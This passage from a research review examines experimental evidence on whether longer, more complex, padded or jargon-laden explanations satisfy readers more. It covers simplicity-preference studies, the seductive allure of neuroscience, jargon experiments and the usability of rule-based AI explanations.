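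Before reading, people had also said how many mechanisms a good answer should include, on a scale from 1 ("only one") to 7 ("many"). The average answers for the six questions ranged from 3.8 to 5.7, so people expected several mechanisms. Most of the joined versions had more mechanisms than people had asked for, but people still rated them well.

Some of the added causes were false. One explanation attributed China's growth partly to a falling death rate, but the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. The researchers suggest that people may assume a cause is true when they are not specifically judging whether it is.

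In *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, a Psychonomic Society commentary on the study, the psychologist Ulrike Hahn points out that explanations often serve to convince people, and that several arguments can make a stronger case than one. She suggests this may be true by the standards of good reasoning as well as psychologically. If so, the preference for joined explanations would be sensible as long as the added causes are real.

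### The case for fewer causes

These results contradict well-known research in which people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine being a doctor on an alien planet. Their patient has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. The students chose the most satisfying explanation from a list, and 96% of those who saw this version chose the single disease.

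The simpler explanation was also shorter. In the sample wording, the option with one disease has six words and the option with two has ten. People chose the shorter text almost every time, but this doesn't show that they like short explanations as such, because the longer option also required them to accept an unnecessary second disease.

Some students may have chosen the single disease because one illness is usually more likely than two, and 39% of those who chose it gave a reason like this. In later experiments, Lombrozo told people how common each disease was. They still favoured the single disease unless the evidence for the other explanation was disproportionately strong or conclusive.

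Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* compared two measures of an explanation's simplicity, the total number of causes and the number of unexplained causes, which are the same root causes that predicted quality on Reddit. In one version of the task, an alien's symptoms require two diseases together. Either a third disease caused both, which makes three causes but only one unexplained, or the two arose independently, which makes two causes, both unexplained. Of 18 people, 15 (83%) preferred the explanation with three causes.

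Another 18 people chose between explanations with one unexplained cause each. Either one disease had led to another that produced the symptoms, or the second disease had arisen by itself. Eight of them (44%) chose the two-disease chain, close to an even split. Text length can't account for the difference between the groups. In both, the explanation with more causes was three words shorter than the other, which had to include a statement that a disease was absent.

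Pacer and Lombrozo then showed 291 people a sample of 120 aliens to show them how often the diseases occurred together. People still chose the explanation with one unexplained cause more often than the frequencies justified. They chose as if that explanation had a prior probability of .69 and its rival .31.

### Recent work on the preference for simplicity

People strongly prefer the simpler explanation when they know little about the probabilities. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) had people rate how satisfying both explanations of the alien's symptoms were on a 100-point scale, and the single disease scored about 37 points higher. After controlling for how probable people thought each explanation was beforehand and how well it would account for the symptoms, they still found a gap of about 28 points.

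Newer studies cast doubt on whether people respond to the number of causes. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that the bias disappeared when the researchers described the more complex explanation more accessibly, or when people had seen several similar problems. The number of causes stayed the same, so people may have been choosing the explanation that was easier to think about, and wording can change how easy an explanation is to think about.

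In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people also make errors because they tend to ignore absent causes. Suppose three causes are each independently present 80% of the time. The first alone can produce the effects, and so can the other two together. The probability that only the first is present is .8 × .2 × .2, or 3.2%. The probability that only the other two are present is .8 × .8 × .2, or 12.8%, four times as high. Someone who ignores the absences compares 80% with 64% and picks the single cause. In three studies with 982 people, many reasoned this way, but did so less when the researchers drew attention to the absent causes.

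Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions* summarises experiments in which 2,820 people compared simple and complex ways of producing an outcome. They preferred the simple ones when they had no figures on how reliable or common the causes were. With those figures, the preference often shrank and reversed.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The tasks are very different. The aliens' doctor has to work out which diseases are present, and already knows that either explanation would fully account for the symptoms. A reader on Reddit has no list of possible causes and is judging whether an answer accounts for an event at all. Zemla and his colleagues suggest that such readers like extra causes because each one makes the event seem more inevitable.

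*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* supports a similar account, with evidence that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts. The preference for simplicity was also stronger for physical systems than for social ones. Diseases are physical, whereas most of the Reddit questions were about societies and their laws.

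People also have a weaker preference for simple explanations when the explanations describe how a cause produces its effect, as Zemla, Sloman and colleagues found in five experiments (*Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*). An explanation with more causes can include more of this detail, which gives readers a greater sense of understanding. The alien explanations only name diseases, so an extra disease adds almost no such detail.

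Researchers also measure complexity in different ways. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, note that people tend to like complexity in studies where they rate it themselves, but tend to prefer simplicity in studies that use an objective measure, such as the number of causes. The Reddit study used people's own ratings and found that they liked complexity (.49). In Liquin and Lombrozo's first study, 184 people rated answers of 34 to 91 words from a book of questions and answers. They found more complex answers more satisfying, but this relation vanished (a coefficient of .02) when the researchers controlled for other ratings, including how much people felt they had learned. When people call an explanation complex, they may mostly mean that it contains a lot of information.

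This resolves only part of the conflict, because the Reddit researchers also counted root causes and found that more were better. The difference between the tasks is the more likely reason for the rest of the conflict.

### Matching the explanation to the event

*Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) proposes that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. On this view, an alien's two symptoms need only a simple explanation, while the growth of China's population needs a more complex one.

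To test this, they wrote short descriptions of invented events, such as a university having a great year. The simple version of each event had one detail and the complex version had three. In one study, 201 people wrote explanations of these events. Two coders rated how complex each explanation was without knowing which version it belonged to. Explanations of the complex events got higher complexity ratings (4.53 against 4.04 on a 10-point scale) and were longer (31 words against 26). Their grade level and number of causes were not reliably higher.

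The correlations among these measures are the most useful result for the question of length.

| | Correlation with the coders' complexity rating |
|---|---|
| Word count | .87 |
| Number of causes | .45 |
| Grade level (Flesch-Kincaid) | .36 |

The correlation for word count is about as high as it could be, because the two coders agreed only moderately (.64), which limits any correlation with their average to about .88. Apart from noise, the coders' impression of complexity was almost the same as length. Grade level predicted that impression poorly and correlated at only .27 with word count, so the formula measures something different.

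In the next study, 523 people each read about two of the events, along with one human-written explanation of each, and rated their satisfaction with the explanations from 1 to 9. Lim and Oppenheimer chose explanations from across the range of rated complexity. For each additional point of complexity, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points for the complex events and 0.24 points for the simple ones.

The difference between the slopes partly supports the proposal. Satisfaction rose with complexity for both simple and complex events, but if people wanted a match, they should have found a very complex explanation of a simple event less satisfying than a simple one. Lim and Oppenheimer call the support modest and suggest that people have a general liking for complexity as well as a preference for a match. They also fitted straight lines, which cannot show whether ratings start to fall beyond some level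 of complexity.

The study is about complexity, but it is close to being a study of length. The more complex explanations did not have more causes. Nearly all had one or two, which the writers described in more depth. In the Reddit experiment, by contrast, the extra text in the joined explanations contained extra causes. Elaboration also differs from padding, since it can tell the reader more about how a cause worked. The researchers did not control how well people wrote, so the longer explanations may again have come from more careful writers.

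The complex events also had longer descriptions, and a long description may lead people to expect a long explanation. Lim and Oppenheimer controlled for this in a final study by giving every event two details and varying only whether the details agreed. A university that had risen in the rankings but also had some bad news counted as more complex than one with only good news. People expected the mixed events to need more complex explanations (5.67 against 5.15 on a 9-point scale). They did not read or rate any explanations, so the study does not show whether a longer one would have satisfied them more.

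Complexity matching could explain why the benefit of longer explanations varied between scenes in the driving study. A car that brakes for a ball may need less explaining than one that enters a roundabout early because an oncoming vehicle has changed lanes. The driving data are public, so researchers could test this by having people rate the complexity of each of the 14 scenes and checking whether word count matters more in the complex ones.

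## Adding padding or jargon to an explanation of fixed content

Zemla and his colleagues added both text and causes when they joined two explanations into one. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) lengthened explanations of findings in psychology without adding reasons. The padding made the explanations more satisfying, but it raised ratings less than a third as much as a real reason did.

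### How the researchers padded the text

In 2008, Weisberg and other colleagues had found that non-experts rated explanations higher when they mentioned the brain, even when the neuroscience was irrelevant to the reasoning. But the versions with neuroscience were always longer, an objection that Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* also raises. Weisberg and colleagues cite Kikas (2003), a study of university students' ideas about physical phenomena, for the finding that people prefer longer explanations even when the added text doesn't improve them. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, cite Kikas for the same preference. Neither paper reports how strong the preference was.

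For the 2015 experiment, the researchers took four of the 18 findings from the original study. Each had a good explanation, which came from the scientists who made the finding or from a textbook, and a circular one, which only restated the finding. Both existed in four versions:

- **Short, without neuroscience:** the 2008 wording.
- **Long, with neuroscience:** also the 2008 wording.
- **Long, without neuroscience:** the short text, padded until it was as long as the version with neuroscience.
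- **Short, with neuroscience:** the long text, cut until it was as short as the version without neuroscience.

The researchers wrote the padding to add nothing of value, and it mentioned only psychological concepts, never the brain or another science. To use an invented example, a padded version of "Babies stare at the wrong total because they have worked out the right one" might begin, "Because of the way infants perceive and think about the situations they meet, babies stare at the wrong total".

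The participants were students at the University of Pennsylvania and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read explanations of all four findings. A person's explanations were either all long or all short, and either all included neuroscience or all left it out. Each explanation was either the good or the circular one, chosen at random. People rated how satisfying each one was, from −3 to +3.

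The abstract reports 322 participants, but the method section lists 204 students and 177 online workers, a total of 381 that matches the sum of the experimental groups. The abstract's totals for the paper's other two studies are also too low (255 instead of 260, and 159 instead of 170), so the abstract's figures may come from an earlier draft.

### A small effect of length

The standard way to compare such effects is to divide the difference between two averages by the typical spread (standard deviation) of the ratings. The result is called Cohen's d:

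length: (0.34 − 0.12) ÷ 1.78 = 0.12

quality: (0.58 + 0.13) ÷ 1.74 = 0.41

| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| With and without neuroscience | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Good and circular | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

A d of 0.12 means that, if the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a long explanation would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a short one about 53% of the time. The figure for good against circular explanations is about 61%, which is also not very high, given that the circular explanations contained no reason.

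The estimated effect of length is also imprecise. The researchers' regression coefficient for length is 0.12, about half the difference between the averages, apparently because they coded short explanations as −1 and long ones as +1. Doubling the coefficient's 95% confidence interval gives a range of 0.04 to 0.42 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

It also varied between the four findings. The table shows the regression coefficients for each, which are again about half the difference in points.

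| Finding | Effect of length | Effect of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Babies' simple arithmetic | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Attentional blink (missing the second of two things shown in quick succession) | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Gender differences in spatial reasoning | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Seeing an object and imagining it | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Only the last of the length effects is significant at the 5% level. The order of the four findings is reversed between the two columns, so length mattered most where people were worst at telling the good explanation from the circular one. For seeing and imagining, the two explanations differed by only a few words, and in a later study many people said the two were equally good. Perhaps readers rely on length when they can't judge the content. But with four findings, a perfectly reversed order would occur by chance one time in 24, and the researchers' model fit best without a separate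 length effect for each finding.

The effect of padding differed by gender. Women rated long explanations 0.38 on average and short ones −0.03, while men rated long ones 0.27 and short ones 0.33. The whole effect therefore came from the women, who made up 60% of the sample. Weisberg and colleagues had not expected this difference, say they cannot explain it, and leave gender out of their other analyses. It may be a chance result from one of several preliminary checks. If it is real, the average effect of 0.22 does not describe either group well.

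Some earlier evidence goes against a general effect of length. According to Weisberg and colleagues, Fernandez-Duque and others had found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings but adding irrelevant social psychology did not, although both made the explanations longer. Weisberg and colleagues reply that material from another field may have seemed out of place and so lowered the ratings. If they are right, padding raises ratings only when it seems to belong in the explanation.

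### Irrelevant neuroscience and its replication

Including neuroscience raised ratings by about as much as padding did, and it still raised them when the versions were the same length. It could also make people less likely to choose a good explanation over a circular one. In a second study, Weisberg and colleagues showed people a good and a circular explanation side by side, both short, and asked which was more satisfying. People picked the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain and 72.0% when both did, but only 51.7% when just the circular one did. One participant who favoured the brain version wrote that "it's more in depth and seems more factual".

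A German group, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), got weaker results in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. They report ratings that 887 biology and biochemistry students gave between 2008 and 2022. Each student read one explanation of the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know what they know. The explanation was either good (people have trouble taking someone else's point of view) or circular (people make more mistakes when judging what others know). Some versions began with a sentence about brain scans and the frontal lobe.

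| Version | Words in the English original | Average rating (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Good, without neuroscience | 29 | 0.83 |
| Good, with neuroscience | 42 | 0.28 |
| Circular, without neuroscience | 29 | −0.04 |
| Circular, with neuroscience | 43 | 0.07 |

Adding thirteen words of irrelevant neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying and barely changed ratings of the circular one. The result comes from one explanation in one lecture course, and Väth and colleagues did not test it statistically. They also report that results varied a lot between individual classes and that the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings.

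They then ran an online experiment with all 18 findings and 430 people, ranging from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with little expertise, but the benefit shrank as expertise rose. Based on their coefficients, it disappears at about 3.3 on their six-level expertise scale, between a science degree (3) and a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field (4). Above that point, neuroscience lowered ratings.

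The ratings also varied between the 18 findings about as much as they did between good and circular explanations. An experiment with only four findings, like Weisberg and colleagues', could therefore get quite a different average if it used a different four.

Väth and colleagues put the neuroscience in a separate sentence, so their versions with neuroscience were also longer. Their experiments do not separate the effect of neuroscience from that of length, and they are not a second test of padding. They do show that readers who recognise extra text as irrelevant can rate an explanation lower because of it. There is much more evidence for the neuroscience effect itself. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which Väth and colleagues cite, covers 60 experiments with 13,800 people and finds a small but highly significant effect among laypeople.

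### Jargon helps circular explanations only

Irrelevant neuroscience usually comes with technical terms. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, studied the effects of jargon itself in nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some earlier researchers had found that jargon made explanations more satisfying, and others that it made them less comprehensible.

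The first three experiments, with about 735 people each, used the same three phenomena: crystals that form in wine, candy that gives off light when crushed, and a link between scented candles and bladder cancer. The explanations were circular in the first experiment, gave part of the mechanism in the second and all of it in the third. Everyone read one explanation in plain words, one with jargon added and one in which jargon replaced some of the plain words. For example, the plain circular explanation for the candles was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, and the version with added jargon followed this with "(specifically, changing base excision repair)".

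| Explanation | Words, plain | Words, jargon added | Satisfaction, plain (1 to 7) | Change when jargon was added | Change when jargon replaced plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 10–15 | 20–22 | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Partial | 24–25 | 34–37 | 3.91 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Complete | 39–44 | 55–62 | 4.40 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 |

Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, whether or not it made them longer. It raised satisfaction by about 0.37 standard deviations, three times the effect of padding in Weisberg and colleagues' experiment. But the circular explanation with jargon, rated about 3.5, was still less satisfying than the partial explanation without jargon.

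In the other two rows, adding jargon made the partial and complete explanations at least a third longer, but people were no more satisfied, which is evidence against a general preference for length. In all three experiments, adding jargon led to ratings about 0.3 points higher than replacing plain wording with jargon. The extra length could explain the higher ratings, but the version with added jargon also kept all the plain wording, and people found it easier to understand.

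Jargon lowered ratings of comprehensibility by between 0.48 and 0.94 points in five of six comparisons. The exception was adding jargon to a circular explanation, which had no significant effect. When jargon replaced plain words in a circular explanation, people were more satisfied with the explanation even though they said they understood it less.

### Gaps and invented words

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice a gap in an explanation and assume the jargon fills it. A reader who doesn't know what base excision repair is may think it connects the candles to the cancer. A complete explanation has no gap to fill, so jargon can only make it harder to read.

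In their fourth experiment, 1,014 people also rated how much each explanation had gaps, meaning that it lacked information it needed to be complete. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and had no detectable effect on complete ones (−0.04). It also made the circular ones seem to have fewer gaps. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, the change in perceived gaps accounted for 0.48 points of the rise in satisfaction, and other routes accounted for 0.37.

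Readers might have learned something from the real terms. To rule this out, the researchers scrambled the letters of each term to make it meaningless, so that "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The 509 people in this experiment still found circular explanations more satisfying when they contained jargon. The total effect was about 0.42 points, roughly half the effect of the real terms in the previous experiment. The two experiments used different groups of people, but the difference suggests that real terms may have some advantage, perhaps because parts of them, such as "repair", are familiar.

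The next experiment comes closest to removing differences in length. Cruz and Lombrozo put the explanations into invented social media posts and cut the jargon down, in one case to the single made-up word "bensatonicity". Posts had 26 to 44 words without jargon and 26 to 45 with it. Each of the 1,012 participants rated only one post. Jargon lowered ratings of perceived gaps by 0.44 points, and each point lower went with satisfaction 0.65 points higher. Jargon therefore raised satisfaction by 0.44 × 0.65, or 0.29 points, through perceived gaps, which was practically all of its effect. This suggests that a meaningless word can make an explanation more satisfying while barely lengthening it.

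A mediation analysis can't prove that the perceived gaps caused the satisfaction. The same people gave both ratings one after the other, and someone who likes an explanation may be inclined to say it has few gaps. Better evidence comes from experiments that drew readers' attention to the gaps.

### Asking readers to explain

In one of these, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it and then rated it again. The question asked for a step that only the complete explanations contained, such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Jargon made circular explanations about 0.95 points more satisfying before the question and about 0.55 points more satisfying afterwards.

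In the other experiment, 512 people read four circular explanations, two with jargon, and then wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena. Afterward, the advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. The exercise removed roughly half of the effect in both experiments. These before-and-after figures are calculated from the published average effect of jargon and its change over time.

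In the writing experiment, ratings for gaps rose for the explanations with jargon (+0.54) but hardly changed for the plain ones (+0.06). Forgetting could have a similar result, because people who no longer remember which explanations had jargon will rate the two kinds more alike, but then the plain explanations' ratings for gaps should have fallen.

After reading an explanation with jargon, people also expected others to think better of the explanation they would write themselves. Only 22% of the explanations they wrote after reading jargon contained any. When 421 other people rated a selection of the written explanations, those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those by people who had read plain explanations. Those that left it out scored 0.14 points higher, which was not significant. The writers chose whether to use the jargon, so those who kept it may also have been better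 writers. Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that reading jargon would make people overestimate their own explanations, but they report that people underestimated them, with or without jargon.

These results all come from explanations of five scientific phenomena, chosen because few people would know them. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that readers who are better informed, or more sceptical about whether a term is relevant, would react differently, as the experts in Väth and colleagues' study did.

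### Technical names for the brain

The third study by Weisberg and colleagues seems to contradict these results. They wrote two short versions of each explanation that mentioned the brain, one with general words such as "brain scans" and the other with technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". The technical terms did not raise ratings. Both versions averaged about 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience.

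The two papers made different comparisons. Cruz and Lombrozo compared jargon with plain text that offered nothing in its place. In Weisberg and colleagues' study, the simpler version already mentioned the brain, which a reader could take as the missing cause. If so, naming the part of the brain would not fill a gap. Half of the explanations were also good, and the gap account predicts little benefit from adding jargon to good explanations. With about 85 people reading each version, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

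### Long words where short ones would do

Difficult words can also count against a writer. Daniel Oppenheimer asked 110 Stanford students whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay sound more intelligent, and 86% said yes. His 2006 paper, *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether this works.

In the first experiment, 71 students each read an extract from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer made a complex version of each extract by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and a moderate version by replacing every third one. These replacements leave the word count nearly unchanged but raise the character count and would normally lower Reading Ease. He combined each student's decision and confidence into a score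 from −7 (certain rejection) to +7 (certain admission). The original extracts averaged 0.67, the moderate versions −0.17 and the complex ones −2.1.

Automatic replacement can produce clumsy sentences, so the students may have been reacting to bad writing rather than long words. Oppenheimer therefore reversed the procedure, replacing the words of nine or more letters in part of a sociology dissertation's abstract with shorter synonyms. Readers of the simplified text rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 among readers of the original. In another experiment, students read one of two translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation, which was also shorter (82 words against 98), judged the author more intelligent.

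Oppenheimer's explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a text. He thinks readers partly mistake their own difficulty for a fault in the author. Consistent with this, printing the same extract in a hard-to-read font lowered ratings of the author's intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04. When low printer toner made the text hard to read, the ratings instead rose from 4.0 to 5.0. He suggests that readers noticed the cause and overcorrected for it.

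The evidence is weaker than his paper implies. The experiments had between 27 and 85 participants, and some reported significance levels don't match the test statistics. For the admission decisions, he reports F(2, 70) = 2.46 as p < .05, but that value corresponds to a p of about .09. For the Descartes translations, F(1, 39) = 3.65 gives about .06. The results all point the same way, but several only just reach the usual significance threshold or fall short of it.

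Oppenheimer's results also fit those of Cruz and Lombrozo better than they first appear to. Replacing each simple word in a personal statement with a long one resembles replacing plain words with jargon in a complete explanation, which also lowered satisfaction in their work. Oppenheimer's readers already understood what the applicant meant, so the long words had no gap in understanding to fill. They were also judging a person, and someone can think poorly of a pompous writer while accepting what the writer says. Oppenheimer limits his conclusion to needless complexity, and allows that experts might think less of an author who avoids the terms of their field.

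### Effort, knowledge or a filled gap

The experiments suggest different reasons why words that explain nothing can raise ratings. One is that readers take length as a sign of effort. Length is a reasonable sign of effort when people write freely, since careless writers tend to write little, as in the driving study. This account would also explain why padding seems to have helped good explanations about as much as circular ones (Weisberg and colleagues' best-fitting model has no interaction between length and quality). But the account is untested, because nobody in these experiments rated how much effort an explanation had taken. Length would also be a poor sign of effort in a chatbot's text, because a language model can easily add another paragraph.

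Readers may instead take long or technical text as a sign that its author knows the subject. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, but made only the circular ones more satisfying. Seeming expert was therefore not enough to make an explanation more satisfying. Satisfaction can also affect how expert the source seems. In *The Message or the Messenger*, a set of studies with mock jurors, an expert witness seemed more expert when the researchers worded the same conclusion in a more satisfying way.

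The gap account has the best support, because it predicted both where jargon would help and what would weaken the effect. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, studied explanations that merely name the thing they are supposed to explain, such as "he can't sleep because he has insomnia" (an invented example). People in Russia and Chile found these more satisfying than open tautologies but less satisfying than proper explanations. If an unfamiliar label works by seeming to fill a gap, people who know what it means should be harder to impress. The researchers did not detect this difference, but the result is uninformative because, by their own calculation, they had at most a 10% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, even with 100 people in each country.

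It is less clear whether the gap account also covers padding. Weisberg and colleagues padded their long versions with psychological concepts, which readers might have taken for part of a mechanism, as other readers did with "bensatonicity". If so, the padding worked as mild jargon, and part of the 0.22 points was not due to length. But padding that filled gaps should have helped circular explanations more than good ones, and there was no sign that it did. Nobody asked the readers of the padded versions whether the explanations seemed to have gaps.

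## Rule lists: longer explanations are rated harder to use

In the experiments with padding and jargon, people mostly only judged a text. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people use explanations to answer questions, and participants rated longer explanations harder to use. The number of concepts they had to work through made more difference than the number of lines.

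### A decision set and three tasks

The explanations were decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. An AI system can make its recommendations with such a set, or a researcher can fit one to a more opaque system to approximate its behaviour. This invented set, in the style of the experiments, describes what an alien likes to eat:

- tired or cold → unwell
- unwell and weekend → soup or grains
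- unwell and laughing → fruit

The first line defines a new concept, "unwell", and the other two use it. Suppose the alien is cold and it is the weekend. Lage and colleagues set three kinds of task:

1. Predict what the system will recommend. Cold means unwell, and unwell at the weekend means soup or grains.
2. Verify a recommendation. Rice fits the rules, because rice is a grain.
3. Judge a change. If "laughing" replaced "weekend", rice would no longer fit, because the third line would apply and it leads to fruit.

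The researchers used aliens because people have no prior beliefs about what aliens eat. Three of the six experiments were about meals and three were about medicines, with the same logical structure. In each domain, one experiment varied the size of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output), one varied the number of concepts (1, 3 or 5), and one varied how often the alien's observed conditions appeared in the rule set (2 to 5 times).

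The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, 150 per experiment, but analysed the answers of only 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who can follow logical rules fairly well, and the rest might have found the long sets even harder. After each answer, before learning whether it was right, people rated how difficult the set was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

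### Lines, concepts and repeated terms

The researchers estimated the effects with linear regressions. Leaving out the terms for the type of task, the one for size is roughly

difficulty = baseline + 0.05 × (number of lines) + 0.12 × (output terms per line)

Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore adds 8 × 0.05, or 0.4 points. The table shows the same calculation for each kind of complexity, using the unrounded coefficients. The first figure in each cell is for medicines and the second is for meals.

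| Change to the decision set | Added difficulty (points) | Added time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight more lines | 0.40, 0.39 | 9, 8 |
| Three more output terms per line | 0.35, 0.35 | 7, 5 |
| Four more concepts | 0.71, 1.02 | 24, 24 |
| Three more appearances of each condition | 0.17, 0.20 | 6, 3 |

Adding four concepts increased rated difficulty about twice as much as adding eight lines, and increased the time people took more than twice as much. Repeated terms had no reliable effect on difficulty or time after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The researchers write that the number of lines slowed people significantly only in the meals experiment, but the p-values in their table suggest it was the medicines experiment (.00001, against .003 for meals). This discrepancy hardly matters because the estimates for the two experiments are so similar.

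Part of the effect of concepts is due to length, because each named concept needs a line to define it. At 0.05 points per line, four definitions would account for at most 0.2 of the 0.7 to 1.0 points. A bigger problem for the comparison is that people had to use every concept to reach the answer but could skip a line that didn't fit the alien in question. The experiments therefore compare extra reasoning steps with extra text that readers could partly skip. The larger effect of the steps is unsurprising, but a line count doesn't distinguish between the two.

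Lage and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give a concept a name. Without the name, the invented set has two longer lines:

- (tired or cold) and weekend → soup or grains
- (tired or cold) and laughing → fruit

The researchers expected named concepts to be quicker to use, but people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster without them and rated those sets 0.1 to 0.2 points easier, possibly because a reader can answer from a single line without first looking up a definition. In this example, both versions have 14 words, and their line counts differ only because the definition is on its own line.

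None of these variations significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told people to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they think people maintained their accuracy by taking longer. Small effects are still possible. In the medicines experiment, each additional output term multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.87 (p = .011, not significant after the correction). If that estimate is right, three more terms would lower someone's accuracy from 90% to about 86%.

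An earlier study by many of the same researchers, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, had 600 recruits and used only the verification task. People rated the explanations from 1 to 10, with 10 being best. Eight more lines lowered the rating by 1.3 points for meals and 1.5 for medicines, and added 26 to 30 seconds to response times. Four more concepts lowered the rating by 0.8 for meals and by a negligible 0.1 for medicines. Longer explanations got worse ratings in both studies, but the earlier ratings don't support the later study's finding that concepts matter more than lines.

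### Ease of use during paid work

These results seem to contradict the driving and Reddit studies, where longer explanations got better ratings. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what people were rating. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the longer report on the experiments by Lage and colleagues, labeled the ratings "subjective satisfaction". They replaced that label with "subjective difficulty of use", which is closer to the question people answered.

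The rating also depended heavily on the task. Each decision set appeared once with each task, with its terms shuffled so that people couldn't rely on memory. In the experiments on size, people rated the sets about one point harder when they had to judge a change than when they had to predict a recommendation. Since the logical structure of the sets was the same, this difference came from the task. It was more than twice the effect of eight extra lines.

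People also had a financial reason to dislike anything that slowed them down. They received a flat $3 and took 19.42 minutes on average, or about $9.27 an hour. Someone who finished in 15 minutes would have earned $12 an hour. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the ratings followed the response times so closely.

A longer explanation of why a car stopped often gives more of the reasons, whereas an extra line in a decision set mostly describes what the system would do in some other case. That line is of little use to someone with one question to answer. It could matter more to someone inspecting the whole system, since detail can help people criticise it.

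The researchers leave open whether people would "still prefer the same properties purely subjectively" if they had no task and so no reason to hurry.

### Rules judged without a task

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) had already come close to testing this. Its researchers used machine learning to produce 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that applied to about the same number of cases. In one pair, the longer rule identified edible mushrooms by four conditions, about the gills, stalk, ring and spores, while the shorter rule used only the smell of anise. The researchers asked 258 people which rule in a pair was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. They paid a fixed amount per judgment, which rewarded rushing, but they removed anyone who spent less than three minutes on a page.

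They measured the relation between length and preference with Kendall's tau, a correlation based on rank order, where 0 means no relation.

| Subject of the rules | Correlation between greater length and plausibility |
|---|---|
| Whether a mushroom is edible | 0.37 |
| Quality of living in a city | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents in a country | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Ratings of films | −0.01 (not significant) |

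People did not reliably prefer the shorter rules in any of the four subjects, and in two they preferred the longer ones. This suggests that people dislike long decision sets only when they have to work through them.

However, some of the preference for longer rules may have come from misreading "and". In a rule, "European capitals and Olympic host cities" means cities that are both, but in everyday speech "friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other. A reader might therefore think that each extra condition widens the rule when it narrows it. In a second experiment, the researchers added test questions that people could pass only if they understood "and" in the logical sense. The correlation for cities disappeared (−0.03), and the one for mushrooms fell to 0.28 but remained significant.

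The extra questions also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The second group may therefore have differed from the first in other ways besides its understanding of "and".

The mushroom example concerns the plausibility of a single rule, not satisfaction with a decision set. Each extra condition in the rule looks like more evidence about the mushroom being judged, so a longer rule can seem better supported. An extra line in a decision set about a different kind of mushroom would not have this advantage.

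The same paper reviews older studies whose results also conflict. In one, 100 students found larger models more comprehensible when the subject was labour, which the researchers expected them to know about, but preferred smaller models when the subject was contact lenses. In another, medical experts rejected a program's rules as too short. Both results suggest that people who know a subject are more willing to accept a long explanation of it.

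### Neither too simple nor too complex

If short explanations leave things out and long ones take effort, people may be most satisfied with explanations of medium length. The most direct evidence for this comes from ratings of counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change for an AI system to give a different result. For example, one told a woman with a high-school education that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

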